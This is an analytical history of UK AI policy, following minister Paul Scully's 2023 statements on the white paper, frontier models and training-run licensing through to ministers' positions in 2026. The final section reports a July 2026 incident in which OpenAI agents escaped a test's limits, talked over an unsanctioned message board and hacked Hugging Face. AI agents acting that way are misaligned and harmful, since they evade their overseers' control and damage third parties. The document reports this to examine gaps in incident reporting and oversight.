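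This was awkward for Scully, who had welcomed Clark's caution in June. Clark had said in the same speech there was time for regulation, "but not much time". The committee wanted the bill to underpin the white paper's approach, according to Wired-Gov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). Its members had spent months taking evidence on AI, so Scully could not easily dismiss their recommendation as hostile or hasty.

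The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's bills for the coming session, contained no AI-specific legislation. Clark had already pointed out to Dawes that this would be the last King's Speech of that Parliament. The white paper had promised the duty on regulators "when parliamentary time allows", but the government's plans for the remaining time did not include it. The committee published ministers' formal reply to its report on 16 November, as UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* shows, three days after Scully left office.

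In its February 2024 response, the department partly accepted the critics' case in principle. It agreed that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country" and set out a case for binding rules on the developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. It said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", and in the meantime asked some regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. The response confirmed Scully's claim that ministers had not rejected legislation for good, but it set no date for introducing any.

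Lawyers interpreted the response differently on the statutory duty. The legal blog Data Protection Report wrote that the government still anticipated introducing the duty after a period without one. Travers Smith reported that the government had no plans to put the principles on a statutory footing. Both could be true if the government expected to act eventually but had scheduled nothing, and in either case regulators waiting for a firmer mandate still did not have one.

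Meanwhile, Parliament extended some regulators' powers in ways that affect AI. The Online Safety Act, passed in October 2023, allows Ofcom to audit the algorithms of online services. The digital markets law that followed in 2024 is not tied to any particular technology, and Hayter had told MPs that it could cover markets driven by AI. He had also identified a gap in the bill, whose power to investigate algorithms covered digital markets but not the rest of the authority's competition and consumer work. These laws are the best evidence for Scully's phrase about building on existing regulation, because they gave regulators new powers without creating an AI regulator, though they did not give the five principles legal force.

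Labour, which had criticised the white paper in opposition, won the July 2024 general election but continued to regulate most uses of AI by sector. By early December 2026, the UK had neither a general AI Act nor the statutory duty the white paper had anticipated.

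## What Scully said about the risks of advanced AI

Most of the white paper's critics focused on specific uses of AI, such as hiring tools and benefit checks. In the summer of 2023, MPs and technology companies were also asking about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. Scully's statements on these systems changed between the end of May and late July. Most of these statements were written answers, so they show the department's position better than his own.

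### From horizon scanning to national security

On 31 May Scully answered a question about how regulation would keep pace with new kinds of AI. According to Parallel Parliament, he pointed mainly to horizon scanning, one of the planned central functions, and promised to keep consulting widely, including with "frontier researchers from industry". He did not mention any particular danger or type of model.

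In early June Scully spoke at a policy conference held by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. His remarks are known only from extracts in press reports. BBC News' *Technology minister urges caution on AI 'Terminator' warnings* reported that several firms had warned the previous week that AI could threaten human existence. Scully told the conference that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario", a reference to the films in which a hostile AI tries to destroy humanity, would miss the good AI was already doing. His examples were protein mapping for medical research and work on climate change. He also described a dystopian and a utopian view of AI and said both were possible.

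Scully therefore did not deny that AI could be catastrophic, but the extracts do not show how likely he thought that was or what he thought the government should do about it. Others suggested specific measures. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said at the same event that the most powerful models might need a safety licence, although he too wanted less alarming rhetoric. Marc Warner, a member of the government's advisory AI Council, had told the BBC that a ban on the most powerful AI might be necessary. He thought narrow tools, such as systems that look for cancer in medical images, could follow the same rules as existing technology.

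Warner's distinction supports the white paper's approach for narrow tools but not for the most powerful models. Smith's remark also complicates Scully's claim later that month that industry supported the government's plans, because a company can welcome flexible rules for users of AI and still want licences for the strongest models.

Scully addressed AGI on 20 June, in reply to an MP who asked about artificial consciousness. He distinguished both ideas from present AI, including generative AI, which produces text or images. He wrote that experts held different views on whether AGI was feasible and when it might arrive. He added that some argued AGI and artificial consciousness were theoretically possible but that "many researchers disagree", according to Parallel Parliament.

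That last claim is the weakest thing Scully said. A researcher may expect AGI but reject machine consciousness, because AGI concerns what a system can do and consciousness concerns whether it has experiences. Scully named no researchers and cited no survey. A disagreement about when AGI might arrive would have been much easier to defend than one about whether it is possible even in theory. He was right that the AI of 2023 was not AGI, but this settled little about policy, because a system could help someone attack a computer network long before it matched people at most intellectual tasks.

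Six days later, in an answer about scrutinising AI companies, Scully wrote that foundation models could pose "significant national security and safety risks". According to Parallel Parliament, he also cited an estimate that they would bring $7 trillion in global growth over ten years. This is consistent with the answer of 20 June, because a model can be dangerous without being AGI, and the two MPs had asked different questions. But it was a change from 31 May, because Scully now linked a serious risk to a type of model, whereas the white paper's approach was to look for risks in particular uses.

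Scully proposed responding with the white paper, the central risk function, the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce and a global summit on AI safety that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that month. None of these required companies to disclose anything or allow inspections, which is roughly what the MP had asked about.

In the Commons debate of 29 June, Scully said that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and how countries could reduce them together. Alex Davies-Jones had asked in the debate about regulating foundation models now, but Scully did not take up the question. In the text of his reply on Parallel Parliament, he does not mention foundation models, although he names ChatGPT and Bard, two products built on them, as signs of a new era. His argument that no country could tackle AI alone was a good reason to hold a summit, but it left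 open what Britain would do about these models at home.

### Why foundation models strain the plan

Regulating AI where people use it is fairly simple when a tool has one purpose and one regulator already knows the field. A foundation model's developer trains it before anyone has decided all its uses, and may then supply it to banks, clinics, employers and the public. Regulators can hold the firms they oversee responsible for their use of the model, but the developer may have no sector regulator, though general laws such as data protection still apply to it.

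Suppose a model tends to invent facts when it summarises long documents. One regulator might find the fault in summaries of loan applications and another in summaries of patients' notes. Each could tell the firms it oversees to add checks or stop using the model, but neither could order the developer to correct the fault for everyone. Some dangers involve no regulated firm, such as when someone at home uses a chatbot to find weaknesses in software. Others can arise while the developer is still testing the model, before it has any users.

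The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the white paper that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, had developed "beyond expectations" in four years. Instead of specific rules, Donelan promised in the foreword to monitor foundation models "in partnership with innovators" and to avoid unnecessary burdens on those deploying AI.

Scully's argument that risk depends on use does not address a fault or dangerous ability in a model that is inherited by every product built on it. Monitoring in partnership with developers also depends on what they choose to share.

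### The July answer on large training runs

The idea of rules for developers came from Sunak. On 4 July, Greg Clark asked him about the biggest danger of AI at the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of Commons select committees. According to the transcript in the committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023), Sunak gave four categories of risk: social and economic disruption; misuse, such as spreading misinformation or exploiting weaknesses in computer systems; models that use tools to act in the real world; and "capability overhangs", meaning undiscovered abilities of a model. Sunak said that the last category tended towards "more existential risk", which went further than anything Scully had said in June.

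Clark then asked whether to expect an AI bill. Sunak would not comment on the next session's legislation, but thought that the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". He listed some possible safeguards:

- watermarking;
- sharing information before a model's release;
- reporting and licensing of large training runs;
- disclosure before training or deployment;
- transparency about the data used in training.

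Clark objected that the companies themselves were calling for legislation. Sunak replied that the companies wanted governments to put safeguards in place, and that the first stages might require only access to the models and safety tests. Some companies had already promised that access.

On 12 July an MP asked the department what it was doing "to implement" the reporting and licensing of large training runs, although Sunak had not decided to introduce either. Scully answered on 20 July that the government was still analysing a range of safeguards. According to Parallel Parliament, he wrote that these "could include" new measures for reporting and licensing, but that it was vital for any proposals to be "rigorously evaluated" first. He also said that the department was considering how its framework would apply to those who develop AI as well as those who deploy it, "with a particular focus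 on foundation models". In this answer, Scully came closer to accepting that regulating uses might not be enough than he had in any of his June statements.

In a training run, a developer passes data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The largest runs can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A rule for large runs needs a threshold, and the obvious measure is the amount of computation. A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. Developers could therefore work out before starting a run whether the rule covered them.

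Under a reporting rule, a developer planning a run above the threshold would have to tell the government, and perhaps give details of its security and, later, its test results. Officials could prepare to examine the model but could not stop the work. Under a licensing rule, the developer would need permission from a body that could set conditions or refuse. Licensing would also require legal penalties. For the most advanced developers, the licensing body would be much like the AI regulator that the government had declined to create.

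There were good reasons to be careful. Computation is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. British rules might also miss most of the important training runs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in 2026 that firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models. Licensing training in Britain would not cover those firms unless Parliament also attached conditions to supplying their models in the UK.

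Scully's demand for evaluation was therefore reasonable for licensing but less persuasive for reporting, which would forbid nothing and would give the government some of the evidence it needed to evaluate stronger measures. He also did not say who would do the evaluation or what result would justify going ahead. On timing, he said only that the consultation response, due later that year, would include an update.

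### From the taskforce to the AI Security Institute

The taskforce developed faster than the rules. By 12 September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Ian Hogarth was giving evidence to peers as its chair in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). The government announced the AI Safety Institute that autumn and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

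Sunak said in July that the summit was "just bringing people together", mainly from like-minded countries. Hayward (2023), in *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*, concluded that nobody should expect it to bring fundamental change. The summit, held at Bletchley Park in early November, achieved more than Sunak had suggested. A week later, Clark congratulated ministers on getting the US, the EU and China to agree a communiqué, and welcomed the agreement on access to frontier models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). But in April 2024 he asked whether the institute had received that access, and whether developers had changed their models on request, according to Parallel Parliament.

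The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament. He told MPs in May 2026 that it was one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models (Westminster Brief). Constantin reported that the institute recently found two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. The government had nothing like this expertise when Scully took office, and the institute's expertise is the best evidence in favour of his reliance on the taskforce.

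The institute's access still depends on the companies. In his October statement, Narayan said ministers had spent the previous few weeks working with the labs and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, which suggests the government thought it could lose that access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when a company and the institute disagree about a model's safety.

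British law still does not require large training runs to be reported or licensed. The committee found that there was no legislative framework for frontier AI. The gaps it listed included insufficient controls on training and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

When Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against a new law on 6 December 2026, he also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, Constantin reported. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. Scully had wanted evidence that new rules would work, whereas Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the models because of them. Evaluation in Britain would not remove that fear, because American companies would decide whether to provide access.

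### Later ministers on AGI

Ministers have changed how they talk about AGI more than they have changed the law. On 26 November 2025 an MP asked the science department about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Narayan replied on 3 December that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". On 21 January 2026 he used nearly the same words about AGI and added that the government was preparing for possible "very rapid AI progress". Parallel Parliament records both statements.

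Scully and Narayan both acknowledged that experts disagree. Scully used this disagreement to distinguish AGI from the AI that the white paper covered, while Narayan still thought the government should prepare. Narayan's response to the uncertainty is better, because a government that waits for experts to agree about a severe risk may run out of time to reduce it. But the MP who asked about superintelligence had also asked about regulation, and Narayan offered only the institute's research and further steps "where required" in answer to that part.

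The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November 2026, when he read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In May 2023, Scully had expected horizon scanning to provide this kind of early warning. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and proposed four principles, one of which was that developers should report incidents quickly. He presented them as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a law.

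### The Hugging Face incident and the duty to report

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in her 4 September letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). The agents did the damage during a test, so a regulator that oversees AI only at the point of use would have had little reason to be involved beforehand.

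OpenAI largely controlled what the public learned. On 24 July the company called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after its review, but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before.

Onwurah asked Narayan which reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She requested a reply by 18 September. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee effectively answered the question about reporting requirements when it listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's framework. Organisations must report some breaches of personal data to the Information Commissioner's Office, but a developer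 whose agents escape a test without exposing personal data has no general duty to tell the government.

In his statement of 12 October, Narayan said that the government was drawing up plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. It was also looking at how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could help to identify and report near misses. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

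Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is right, the clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's argument in December that no single country could pass a law on frontier AI. Officials would receive near-miss reports only after something had gone wrong, whereas with the reporting that Scully mentioned in July 2023, they could have learned about a powerful model before its developer had finished training it.
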